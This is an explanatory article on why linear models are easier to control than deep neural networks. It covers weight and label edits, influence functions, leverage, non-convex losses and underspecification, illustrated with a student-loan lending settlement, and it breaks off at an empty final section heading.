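# Why linear models are easier to control than deep neural networks, and what this means for debugging and bias correction

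## What does it mean to control a model?

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to examples. When the fitted model makes errors, or treats one group of people worse than another, its developer wants to change that behaviour without changing the rest. How far this is possible depends on the kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a developer can often calculate the effect of changing a weight. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, and the developer usually has to make a change and test the result.

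A lending case illustrates what can be changed in a model. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes an agreement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. According to the settlement's legal document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest at first scored refinancing applicants with a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a given college. It added a subscore to each applicant's total, which the office alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. Earnest denied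 the allegations. Under the settlement, it must test its models, retrain or modify them where the law requires, and keep the Cohort Default Rate out of all of them.

### Linear models and deep networks

A linear model computes a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is a feature, a number that describes the applicant, such as income or the default rate of the applicant's college. Each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant added for every applicant. A scorecard that adds up subscores is a model of this kind. Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that only in linear models does the same change in an input always produce the same change in the output, whatever the starting values.

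Lenders usually want a probability, and a score can be any number. Logistic regression converts one into the other with a fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models this way, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a smaller example, a film-review classifier with six features, including counts of positive and negative words and a marker for the word "no". One review scores 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a 70% probability that the review is positive. It contains "no", which has a weight of −1.2. A developer who sets that weight to zero knows, without running the model, that the score will rise to 2.033 and the probability to 88%. Reviews without "no" keep the same scores.

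The weights come from training. A training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and for logistic regression the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The loss on the review above is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. Training searches for the weights that minimize the average loss over all examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. On a single example, the step for weight wⱼ is proportional to (p − y)xⱼ, the error times the value of the feature. Retraining means running this search again after the data have changed.

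A deep network is a chain of functions, which the course notes *Neural Networks* (2026) write as:

ŷ = f_L( … f₂(f₁(x)) … )

Each f is a layer that computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a nonlinear function to each sum. Jurafsky and Martin describe the whole network as logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. People design the features of a classic linear model by hand, whereas the middle layers of a network learn their own. The last layer is typically a linear model again, but its features are learned numbers that nobody has named. If a deep network had scored Earnest's applicants, it might not have had a single weight for a college's default rate. The first layer could have combined that variable with many others, and every later layer could have combined the results again.

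### Where a developer can intervene

To make a data edit, a developer adds, removes, relabels, rewrites or reweights training examples, then retrains the model. A lender whose model learned from old underwriting decisions might replace those decisions with records of who repaid. It might also give some applicants' records more weight in the loss, or delete a variable from every record. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a robot-learning project that identified harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

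In a weight edit, the developer changes the trained parameters directly, without retraining the model. In a scorecard, this can be as simple as setting the Cohort Default Rate's weight to zero. In a deep network, the developer first has to work out which of the many weights cause the unwanted behaviour.

Activation steering leaves both data and weights alone. While the network runs, the developer takes the list of numbers h that some layer has just produced and adds a chosen direction v to it, with strength α:

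h → h + αv

Steering a model means adding a vector, αv, to the numbers it computes with. This is of little use in a linear model with weights w, because adding αv to the features shifts every score by the same amount, α(w · v), and the developer could get the same result by changing the constant b. In a deep network, the addition passes through all the remaining layers, and its effect can differ from one input to the next.

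Orgad and colleagues also count changes to a model's input, such as a better prompt, as control. A prompt can change an answer without changing the model.

### Reach, predictability and side effects

Suppose the developer wants the loan model to stop penalising graduates of certain colleges. Reach is whether any permitted change will achieve this, and how large that change must be. Deleting the Cohort Default Rate may not be enough if the applicant's postcode or degree carries much of the same information. Predictability is whether the developer can know the result before retraining or running the model. Side effects are unintended changes, such as misjudging more borrowers overall or starting to penalise a different group.

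Controlling a model involves predicting what a change will do, getting the wanted behavior, and keeping the model useful. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who retrains a network on twenty versions of the data may get one network that behaves as wanted, without knowing beforehand which version would produce it. Setting every weight of a scorecard to zero predictably ends the unequal treatment, but it also gives every applicant the same score, so the lender can't use it to choose between them.

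### How researchers have measured control

The most direct measure compares what happened with what somebody asked for. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, applied it to topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes and are neither linear models nor deep networks. A topic is a ranked list of words, and a user can ask the system to add a word, remove one or move one up. For such requests the control score is:

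control = actual change in rank / expected change in rank

A score of 1.0 means full compliance, and a negative score means the word moved the wrong way. Kumar and colleagues tested three systems with simulated users on 7,000 news articles. Two of the systems used informed priors, which are starting assumptions that favour the requested word until the data outweigh them. The third constrained which topic each occurrence of a word could belong to.

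In one trial the user wanted "injustice" in a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. The constraint system lifted it only to 631st, because the articles did not contain enough occurrences of the word. Informed priors put it in first place. When a simulated user asked for a new topic built from randomly chosen words, the constraint system scored 0.08 and the other two 0.98 and 1.0. The constraints generally gave more coherent topics, however, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that control is always desirable when a request contradicts the data. Their score also has a limited scope: it covers the words or documents named in the request, and only after the model has run again. (Work on rule-based data edits, which belongs with the comparisons across model families, uses two scores.)

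*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) also measures side effects, in language models that rewrite text on request. It places each text on four scales: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request defines a move from the text's starting position to a target, and the gap between the target and the actual result has two parts. Miscalibration is the part along the requested direction, meaning too much or too little of what the user wanted. Side effects are the part at right angles to that direction, expressed as a share of the total movement. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, where zero would be ideal. When asked to make a text harder to read, the model tended to make it more formal too.

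A smaller Llama model in the same study returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but makes no progress towards the target. Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on two of the scales to reduce the total error. The copying stopped and the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The model had become better at moving towards the target but no better at leaving the other scale unchanged.

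Reach has its own literature. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs drive a system. The reachable set of a model, for a given opening prompt, contains every output value that some sequence of user inputs can produce. The model is controllable on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every opening prompt. Since nobody can try every input, Cheng and colleagues sample. They divide the possible outputs into N bins and show that

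m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bin that the sampled inputs hit with probability p or more. For ten bins, with δ and p both at 0.05, that makes 104 samples. The method needs no knowledge of the model's insides.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Two of the models could reach the whole range within five turns when the prompt included five worked examples, but none could without examples. The models often overshot despite the feedback. Larger models reached more of the range, but even one with 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. So even when a model can produce a value, the user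 may have little idea which request will produce it.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap with human users. Participants saw a picture made by an image generator and tried to reproduce it by prompting the same generator, so the model was able to produce the target. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper adds that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable, so a measure of control means little without a measure of what the model can produce.

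Controllability here means how well someone can make an intended change to a model's behaviour, judged by reach, predictability and side effects together. This is a broader meaning than in *GenCtrl*. The person making the change is usually a developer who edits data, weights or internal activity, and only occasionally a user who writes prompts.

### Controllability and interpretability

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) defines controllability as the ability to cause reliable, targeted changes from outside a model, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. Its main example is activation steering. Controllability differs from interpretability, which is how well a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. People often expect an interpretable model to be controllable too, and the evidence on this is mixed.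 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates the two within a single language model. Its attribution tools trace an output back to input words, internal concepts and similar training texts, and a separate steering tool changes the concepts while the model runs.

Being able to control a model does not prove that we understand it. A steering vector may reliably make a model more polite. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this lets the user control politeness but does not show that the model has an internal variable for it. The vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

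Linear models have a reputation for being easy to understand, and Lipton examined that reputation by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has its own intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will reach a unique solution even on data they have not yet seen.

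A linear model with a handful of plain features has all three kinds of transparency. With thousands of features, nobody can work through the sum. Linear models also often need features built from elaborate combinations of the raw data to compete with networks on accuracy, and the weights on such features don't mean much. Even a weight on a plain feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A linear model with thousands of engineered features may therefore keep only its algorithmic transparency, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow.

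Räz accepts much of this but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to understand as it takes more inputs. Räz thinks the fragility of the weights is a problem with how the model relates to the world, and that a person can still understand the function the model computes.

For a developer who wants control, losing the other two kinds of transparency may matter less than it seems. A sum of ten thousand terms is too long to check by hand, but the developer can still calculate how changing one weight affects it. And if training has a unique solution, a data edit has one definite result, which the developer may be able to work out in advance.

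## Why do linear models respond predictably to changes?

### Changing a weight

If a developer adds d to the weight wⱼ of a linear model, every score changes by d times feature j:

new z = z + d·xⱼ

Changing the weight on xⱼ changes only that term in the sum, so the developer can work out from the data alone which cases' scores will change and by how much. The score changes twice as much for a case where xⱼ is 2 as for one where it is 1.

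In logistic regression, the same change in score can change the probability by different amounts. The edit that raised the film review from 70% to 88% would raise another review that contains "no" and has a score of 5 only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The sigmoid's slope is never steeper than 1/4, so the probability never changes by more than a quarter of the change in score.

The developer can predict side effects in the same way, but can't always avoid them. Setting the weight on Earnest's Cohort Default Rate to zero changes the score of every applicant whose college has a rate above zero. The developer can't use this one weight to change the scores of only some of those applicants.

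### Changing a label

A data edit affects the weights only through retraining, so its result is harder to foresee. For least-squares regression, a linear model that predicts a number directly, without a sigmoid, the developer can still calculate it exactly. Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Let X be a table with one row of features for each training example, and let y be the column of labels. At the minimum, the slope of L is zero in every direction, which gives:

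XᵀX w = Xᵀy, and therefore w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The inverse matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ exists as long as no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. It depends on the inputs and not on the labels. So if the label yᵢ changes by dy, the weights change by:

Δw = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ dy

This is exact for a label change of any size, and the effects of several label changes simply add up.

For example, a developer trains a linear model with two features and no constant on three examples, A, B and C. Their labels, 1, 0 and 1, give the weights (1, 0), which fit all three examples perfectly. The developer then relabels C from 1 to 0. The inverse matrix has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying it by C's features, (1, 1), gives (1/3, 1/3). The change in label, dy, is −1, so both weights fall by 1/3.

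| Point | Features | Old label | Old prediction | New label | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The developer knows all of this before retraining. But the edit fails to lower C's prediction to 0, as it should have, and it makes two correct predictions wrong.

C's prediction moved by two-thirds of the change in its label. Statisticians call this fraction the leverage of an example:

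hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

An example has high leverage when few other examples resemble it. To bring C's prediction down to 0, the developer would have to give C a label of −1/2, which would lower the predictions for A and B by 1/2 each.

The formula also helps a developer choose which labels to change. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) expresses a least-squares prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ zᵢyᵢ, where each zᵢ depends only on the inputs. Sorting the examples by the size of zᵢ then identifies the best labels to flip, up to a fixed maximum number, though the same ranking is only a heuristic for neural networks.

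### Removing an example

Removing an example changes XᵀX as well as the labels. There is still an exact formula for least squares, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, take from the statistics of the 1970s:

Δw = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the prediction minus the label. Suppose C's new label of 0 was a mistake, and the developer deletes C. The model predicts 1/3 for C, so r is 1/3, and C's leverage is 2/3. Deleting C raises both weights by 1/3, returning them to (1, 0).

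When a developer removes several examples, the individual effects do not simply add up. Hu and colleagues show that removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. With three copies and a leverage of 0.3, removing all of them has 21 times the effect of removing one, because any remaining copy keeps the weights close to where they were. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two examples changes a prediction less than removing only one of them.

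An exact formula gives the effect of removing any given group of examples, but finding the most influential group is a separate problem. Hu and colleagues prove that picking the examples with the largest individual effects can fail, even in linear regression. Recalculating the effects after each removal partly solves this.

### Convexity in logistic regression

Logistic regression has no closed formula for its weights, because each predicted probability depends on all of them through the sigmoid. Training therefore has to search for the minimum of the loss. The result is still predictable because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The graph is shaped like a bowl, without separate valleys where the search could get stuck.

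The curvature of the bowl is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For the average cross-entropy loss over n examples it is:

H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

Every term in this sum curves upwards or is flat. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, it is strictly convex and cannot have more than one minimum. Developers usually ensure this by adding a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², which statisticians call regularisation. The penalty also guarantees that a minimum exists when the data are separable, because without it the weights could grow without limit.

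When the loss has a single minimum, retraining reaches the same weights regardless of the starting point or the order of the examples, as long as training runs until it converges. The developer can often estimate those weights without retraining.

### The influence function

The estimate comes from asking how the minimum moves when one example counts slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. Let R(w) be the average loss, with its minimum at ŵ, and give one example z an extra weight ε. Training now minimizes R(w) + εL(z, w). If the minimum moves by Δ, the slope at the new minimum must be zero:

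∇R(ŵ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, ŵ + Δ) = 0

The slope of R was zero at ŵ, so after a small move it is approximately HΔ. The slope of L(z) is still close to g, its gradient at the old weights. This leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and therefore:

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The influence function is −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and g is the gradient of the example's loss. Removing an example sets ε, the extra weight on its loss, to −1/n, which changes the model's weights by about (1/n)H⁻¹g. In logistic regression, g is (p − y)x, so an example has more influence when the model predicts it badly. It also has more influence when few other examples vary in the same direction, because they then constrain the weights less in that direction.

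Relabelling an example replaces one gradient with another. In logistic regression the difference works out to:

Δw ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹x dy

This is the least-squares formula, except that each example counts in proportion to p(1 − p). The least-squares formula is exact, but this one is an approximation because p(1 − p) changes with the model's weights.

The smallest logistic regression has only a constant, b. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers repaid their loans. Training sets b to 1.386, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 80%. If the developer relabels one repaid loan as a default, the estimated change in b is −1/16, or −0.0625, and the true change is −0.0614. For 20 relabelled loans, the estimate is −1.25 and the true change is −0.98. The predicted probability should fall to 60%, but the estimate gives 53%.

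### When the estimate is accurate

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, that training has reached the minimum, and that the change is small. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 weights. For a test image that the model got wrong, they removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

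The researchers also tested a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Their estimates were considerably too large, but estimates calculated with a slightly rounded corner correlated with the true changes at 0.95. For deep networks, whose losses are not convex, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) cites studies in which the estimates disagreed with retraining.

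Even for linear models, the influence function only approximates the effect of removing an example. It uses the Hessian from before the removal, although removing an example reduces the curvature of the loss. In least squares, this omits the division by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. When the developer deletes the mislabelled point C, the influence function estimates that each weight will rise by 1/9, a third of the true increase.

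This matters most when a model has many features relative to its examples, because leverages are then high. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divided each example's estimate in logistic regression by 1 minus that example's leverage. They tested the correction on image, email and sound data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. One dataset, photographs of dogs and fish, had 1,800 examples and 2,048 features. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones were close to the results of retraining. In a task of telling cats from dogs, the ordinary estimates did not even rank the groups of removed examples correctly. With a strong penalty on large weights, the two estimates agreed.

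A method that needs more computation, called a Newton step, uses the Hessian of the remaining data to take a single step towards the new minimum. For least squares, it gives the exact answer. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins calculated its error in logistic regression with n examples and d features, when a developer removes k examples at random. For normally distributed features, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is proportional to kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k). Doubling the data cuts both errors to roughly a quarter.

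### Removing large groups of examples

Developers often want to remove a group of examples, such as all those from one hospital or one annotator. The influence function is built for small changes, so it might be expected to fail here. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this with logistic regression on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam, dog and fish photographs, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose many of the groups to make the estimates as bad as possible, for example by collecting similar examples or those with the most influence on one test case.

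The estimates ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation with the actual effects of between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. But the estimated sizes of the effects were often far off, and usually too small. The Newton step came much closer, though it was less accurate on the hospital data. A developer could use influence estimates to choose which group to remove, then take a Newton step or retrain to find out how much the model will change.

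Koh and colleagues do not think the good rankings are guaranteed. They constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Rubinstein and Hopkins later offered an explanation for why the rankings are usually good. If most examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates their effects by a similar factor, which preserves their order.

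The labels for the chemical and disease texts came from rules that people had written, and each rule labelled all its examples positive or all negative. Rules that covered more examples had more influence, but a rule's accuracy made no clear difference. Removing a rule with wide coverage had the side effect of shifting the balance between positive and negative examples, so the model became better at one class and worse at the other.

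### Flipping a single prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, 2023) studied which training examples are responsible for a given prediction by looking for the smallest set whose removal would flip it. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and five text-classification tasks with 6,920 to 18,000 training examples. The inputs were either simple word features or numbers from BERT, a pretrained language model.

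The researchers' method estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability, then sorts the examples and adds up the estimates until the total change would push the prediction across the decision threshold. A refined version updates the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the one it has found. The researchers then removed the set and retrained the model to see whether the prediction flipped.

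When the refined version found a set, it contained on average between 1% and 4.4% of the training data, depending on the task and features. Some sets were much smaller. In one case, the model had wrongly classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have reversed this. That training review was negative and, like the test review, mentioned sex and drugs, but the two had little else in common. The refined version found small sets even for some confident predictions.

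Relabelling should need fewer examples than removal because, in the influence formulas, removing an example shifts the weights in proportion to p − y, while relabelling it shifts them in proportion to 1. If the model gives a positive example a probability of 90%, relabelling has ten times the estimated effect of removal. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) confirmed the advantage in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. On loan data they needed to relabel 67 examples on average, compared with 440 for the refined removal method. The figures were 49 and 412 for hate speech, and 139 and 637 for film reviews.

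They report that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples "can always flip a prediction", but their results are weaker. The sets of examples to relabel were often that small, yet only 39% to 87% of the test predictions flipped after retraining. The table compares the two approaches using word features for the texts and applicant data for the loans. "Found" is the share of test cases for which the method found a set, and "flipped" is the share whose prediction changed after retraining.

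| Task | Removal: found | Removal: flipped | Relabelling: found | Relabelling: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Student essays | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| Loans | not tested | not tested | 61% | 49% |

Relabelling found a set for more test cases on the essays and hate speech, but its estimates were less reliable. One likely reason is that it makes a larger change to each example, and the influence function works best for small changes. Removal estimates were also less reliable with the BERT features. On tweets, removal found a set for 90% of test cases, but only 68% flipped.

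The relabelling study also included a test for bias. The researchers gave every borrower in the loan data an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and then marked 90% of the creditworthy X borrowers as defaulters. Among the borrowers the trained model misclassified, falsified records made up an average of 60% of the relabelling set for those with tag X and 23% for those with tag Y. A reviewer reading these sets would have had a good chance of noticing the false labels.

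The relabelling method worked less well on other data. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 15 datasets, and in only two did it find a set of training examples to relabel for every test case. It succeeded for 19% of cases in census data and 8% in handwritten-digit data. Their own method always found a set, but some sets were large. On loan data, they averaged 31% of the training examples. On the digits, retraining produced the wanted class only 17% of the time.

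Gupta and colleagues also study the smallest number of labels that must be changed so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and puts the test case in the wanted class. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. So even when a developer can predict what an edit will do, finding the smallest edit that does what they want may be impractical. The difficulty also depends on which edits are allowed. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that a single added example, if its features can take any values, can make any chosen weights optimal in linear or logistic regression.

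### Correlated features

Sometimes a developer can predict what a linear model will do but can't learn much from its weights. Suppose two features almost always agree, such as the default rates of a college and of a degree course. If the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), both with the label 1, least squares gives the weights (1, 0). If the second label changes to 1.01, the weights become (0, 1), so a change of 0.01 in one label moves all the weight from the college to the degree course.

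The formula for Δw predicts this exactly. Because the two features are nearly identical, XᵀX is close to having no inverse, and the entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹ are around 20,000. The predictions for the training examples hardly change, since both sets of weights give almost the same sum. But the prediction for an applicant with the unusual features (1, 0) changes from 1 to 0.

This makes weight edits risky. If the developer sets the college's weight to zero, both training predictions fall to 0 when the weights are (1, 0), but nothing changes when they are (0, 1). A penalty on large weights adds λ to the diagonal of XᵀX, which makes the fit more stable and tends to divide the weight between correlated features.

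Correlation also limits what a developer can achieve by deleting a feature. If they remove the college's default rate from the original data and retrain, the degree course receives a weight of 0.995, and neither prediction changes by more than 0.005. The degree course has become a proxy for the college. The developer could have calculated this result before retraining, but they would still need another way to stop the model from penalising the same applicants.

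### Exceptions that the features cannot express

In the example with points A, B and C, relabelling C failed to bring its prediction down to 0 because C's features are the sum of A's and B's. C's prediction must therefore always be the sum of theirs, so no choice of weights can match all three labels (1, 0 and 0). Giving C more weight in the training loss would bring its prediction closer to 0, but would also make the predictions for A and B worse.

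Adding a constant helps with these three points, but the problem returns with a fourth. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants who have exactly one of two features and refuse those who have both or neither. In any linear model, the scores for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the scores for the two applicants with one feature each. If approval requires a score above zero, the first total would have to be zero or less and the second above zero. Because the totals are equal, no edit to the data or weights can make the model follow the lender's rule.

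The developer can solve the problem by adding a feature such as x₁x₂, which is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The weights (1, 0, −1) then fit the labels 1, 0 and 0 exactly, and relabelling C no longer affects the predictions for A or B. But the developer has to know which feature to add. A model with ten features has 45 possible products of two different features, and a model with a thousand has 499,500.

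## Why is the effect of a data change harder to predict in a deep network?

A deep network can learn a feature such as x₁x₂, so its developer doesn't have to know beforehand which feature to add. Data edits can therefore change the model in more ways than they could in a linear model. But their effect is harder to calculate, because the loss doesn't have a single minimum and the features can change when the labels change.

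### Many minima

Take the points A, B and C again, with the labels 1, 0 and 0 that two weights could not fit. A small network can fit them with hidden units of the form max(0, s), which output a weighted sum s if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here are two networks that do so:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The networks f and g both output 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so both have a training loss of zero. But for a new case with features (2, 1), f outputs 0 and g outputs 1. A developer who relabels C and retrains may get either network, or another one that fits equally well.

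Multiplying weights together is enough to make a loss non-convex. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two weights in a chain. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A penalty on large weights gives logistic regression a single minimum, but a small penalty leaves this model with two.

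Without the penalty, every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum, including (2, 1/2). The loss is flat along this curve, so the Hessian has no inverse, and the influence function, −H⁻¹g, is undefined. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives this as one reason why the classical formula does not suit modern networks. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the Hessian's diagonal. That makes the calculation possible, but the result is the influence for a different loss, one that also penalizes moving the weights away from their current values.

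### The path of training

When there are several minima, the starting weights and the order of the data help determine which one training reaches. For example, suppose a developer trains a linear model without a penalty on A and C only, both with the label 1, and gets the weights (1, 0). The developer then deletes A, and any weights that add up to 1 fit the remaining example. Gradient descent from (0, 0) now ends at (1/2, 1/2) and predicts 1/2 for A. If the developer instead continues from the old weights, they stay the same, and the prediction for A remains 1. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call these procedures cold-start and warm-start retraining. They give the same model in logistic regression with a penalty, but often give different models in a deep network.

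Developers usually draw a network's starting weights at random and shuffle its training data, and a number called the seed determines both. Because different seeds can produce different models from the same data, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how a data edit changes the whole distribution of outcomes across seeds. The paper finds training examples that greatly change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean.

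Measuring such effects directly takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured how removing each of 50 text sequences from a set of 1,024 affected a language model. The experiment used 50 seeds to average out the randomness. Each seed required one model trained on all the data and 50 models each trained with a different sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

The effect of a data change is hard to predict in a deep network even though the developer knows the training rule completely. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to complex systems in nature, such as predator and prey populations. The update to each weight depends on all the other weights, and every update alters the next one. They cite experiments in which changing only the parameters of the distribution used to draw the starting weights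 changed the test error by up to 12%, or determined whether training converged. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers can seldom predict even the general effect of such a choice before training.

Training is predictable in some respects. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks with 0.6 million to 50 million weights that learned to classify the same photographs. The networks differed in design and training method, but their predictions passed through a similar, narrow range of states during training. Fifty dimensions captured 98% of the differences between these states, and linear models followed similar paths. This suggests that the data strongly constrain what networks learn overall, but a developer can't use this finding to predict how one edit to the data will change one prediction.

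### Features that move with the data

Suppose a network has one hidden layer with weights U and a last layer with weights v:

h(x) = φ(Ux), f(x) = v · h(x)

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and h(x) is the list of features that the network has learned for input x. If U were fixed, the last layer would be an ordinary linear model. With H as the table of learned features for all training examples, least squares would give the effect of relabelling one example exactly:

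Δv = (HᵀH)⁻¹h(xᵢ) dy

This is the earlier formula with H in place of X. But training changes U as well. For the squared error, the gradient for the weights uₖ of hidden unit k is:

∂L/∂uₖ = Σ 2(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) vₖ φ′(uₖ · xᵢ) xᵢ

The label yᵢ appears in this gradient, so relabelling one example changes how the hidden units learn, and with them the features of every other example. The table X stays the same when a label changes, but H does not. After retraining, the output for any case x has changed by:

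Δf(x) = Δv · h(x) + v · Δh(x) + Δv · Δh(x)

The linear formula gives only the first term. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, with v = 2 and h(x) = 3, so its output is 6. Treating the features as fixed, the developer calculates that a data change will raise v to 2.5 and the output to 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. If retraining also lowers h(x) from 3 to 2, the output instead falls to 2.5 × 2 = 5.

The same difference affects every step of training. Mao and colleagues show that when gradient descent fits a linear model by least squares, the list of training errors r changes at each step by:

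rₜ₊₁ = (I − αK)rₜ, with K = XXᵀ/n

Here α is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Since K depends only on the inputs, the developer can calculate the errors after a thousand steps by multiplying r by the same matrix a thousand times. In a deep network, the corresponding matrix depends on the current weights, so it changes as the features change.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

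Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. That does not help when many different models score equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of these models.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes stress tests on networks that differed only in arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed. Some tests compared accuracy across subgroups, some used data from a different source, and others altered one aspect of an input to see whether the output changed unexpectedly. Networks with equivalent scores on ordinary tests gave different results on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language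 processing and predictions from health records.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. As an example of a data flaw, they mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. If the ink helps to predict the label, using it makes a model more accurate, so retraining with another seed should not help. In an underspecified problem, an equally accurate model without the fault may exist, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Simple models can also be underspecified, and the paper includes an example from medical genomics.

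It is hard to judge a data edit from a single retraining run because the random seed can also change a deep network's errors. If a lender removes some old decisions, retrains its network with a new seed and finds fewer errors for one group of borrowers, the seed may have caused the improvement. To find out, the lender would have to train several networks with different seeds on each version of the data.

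### The dispute over influence functions

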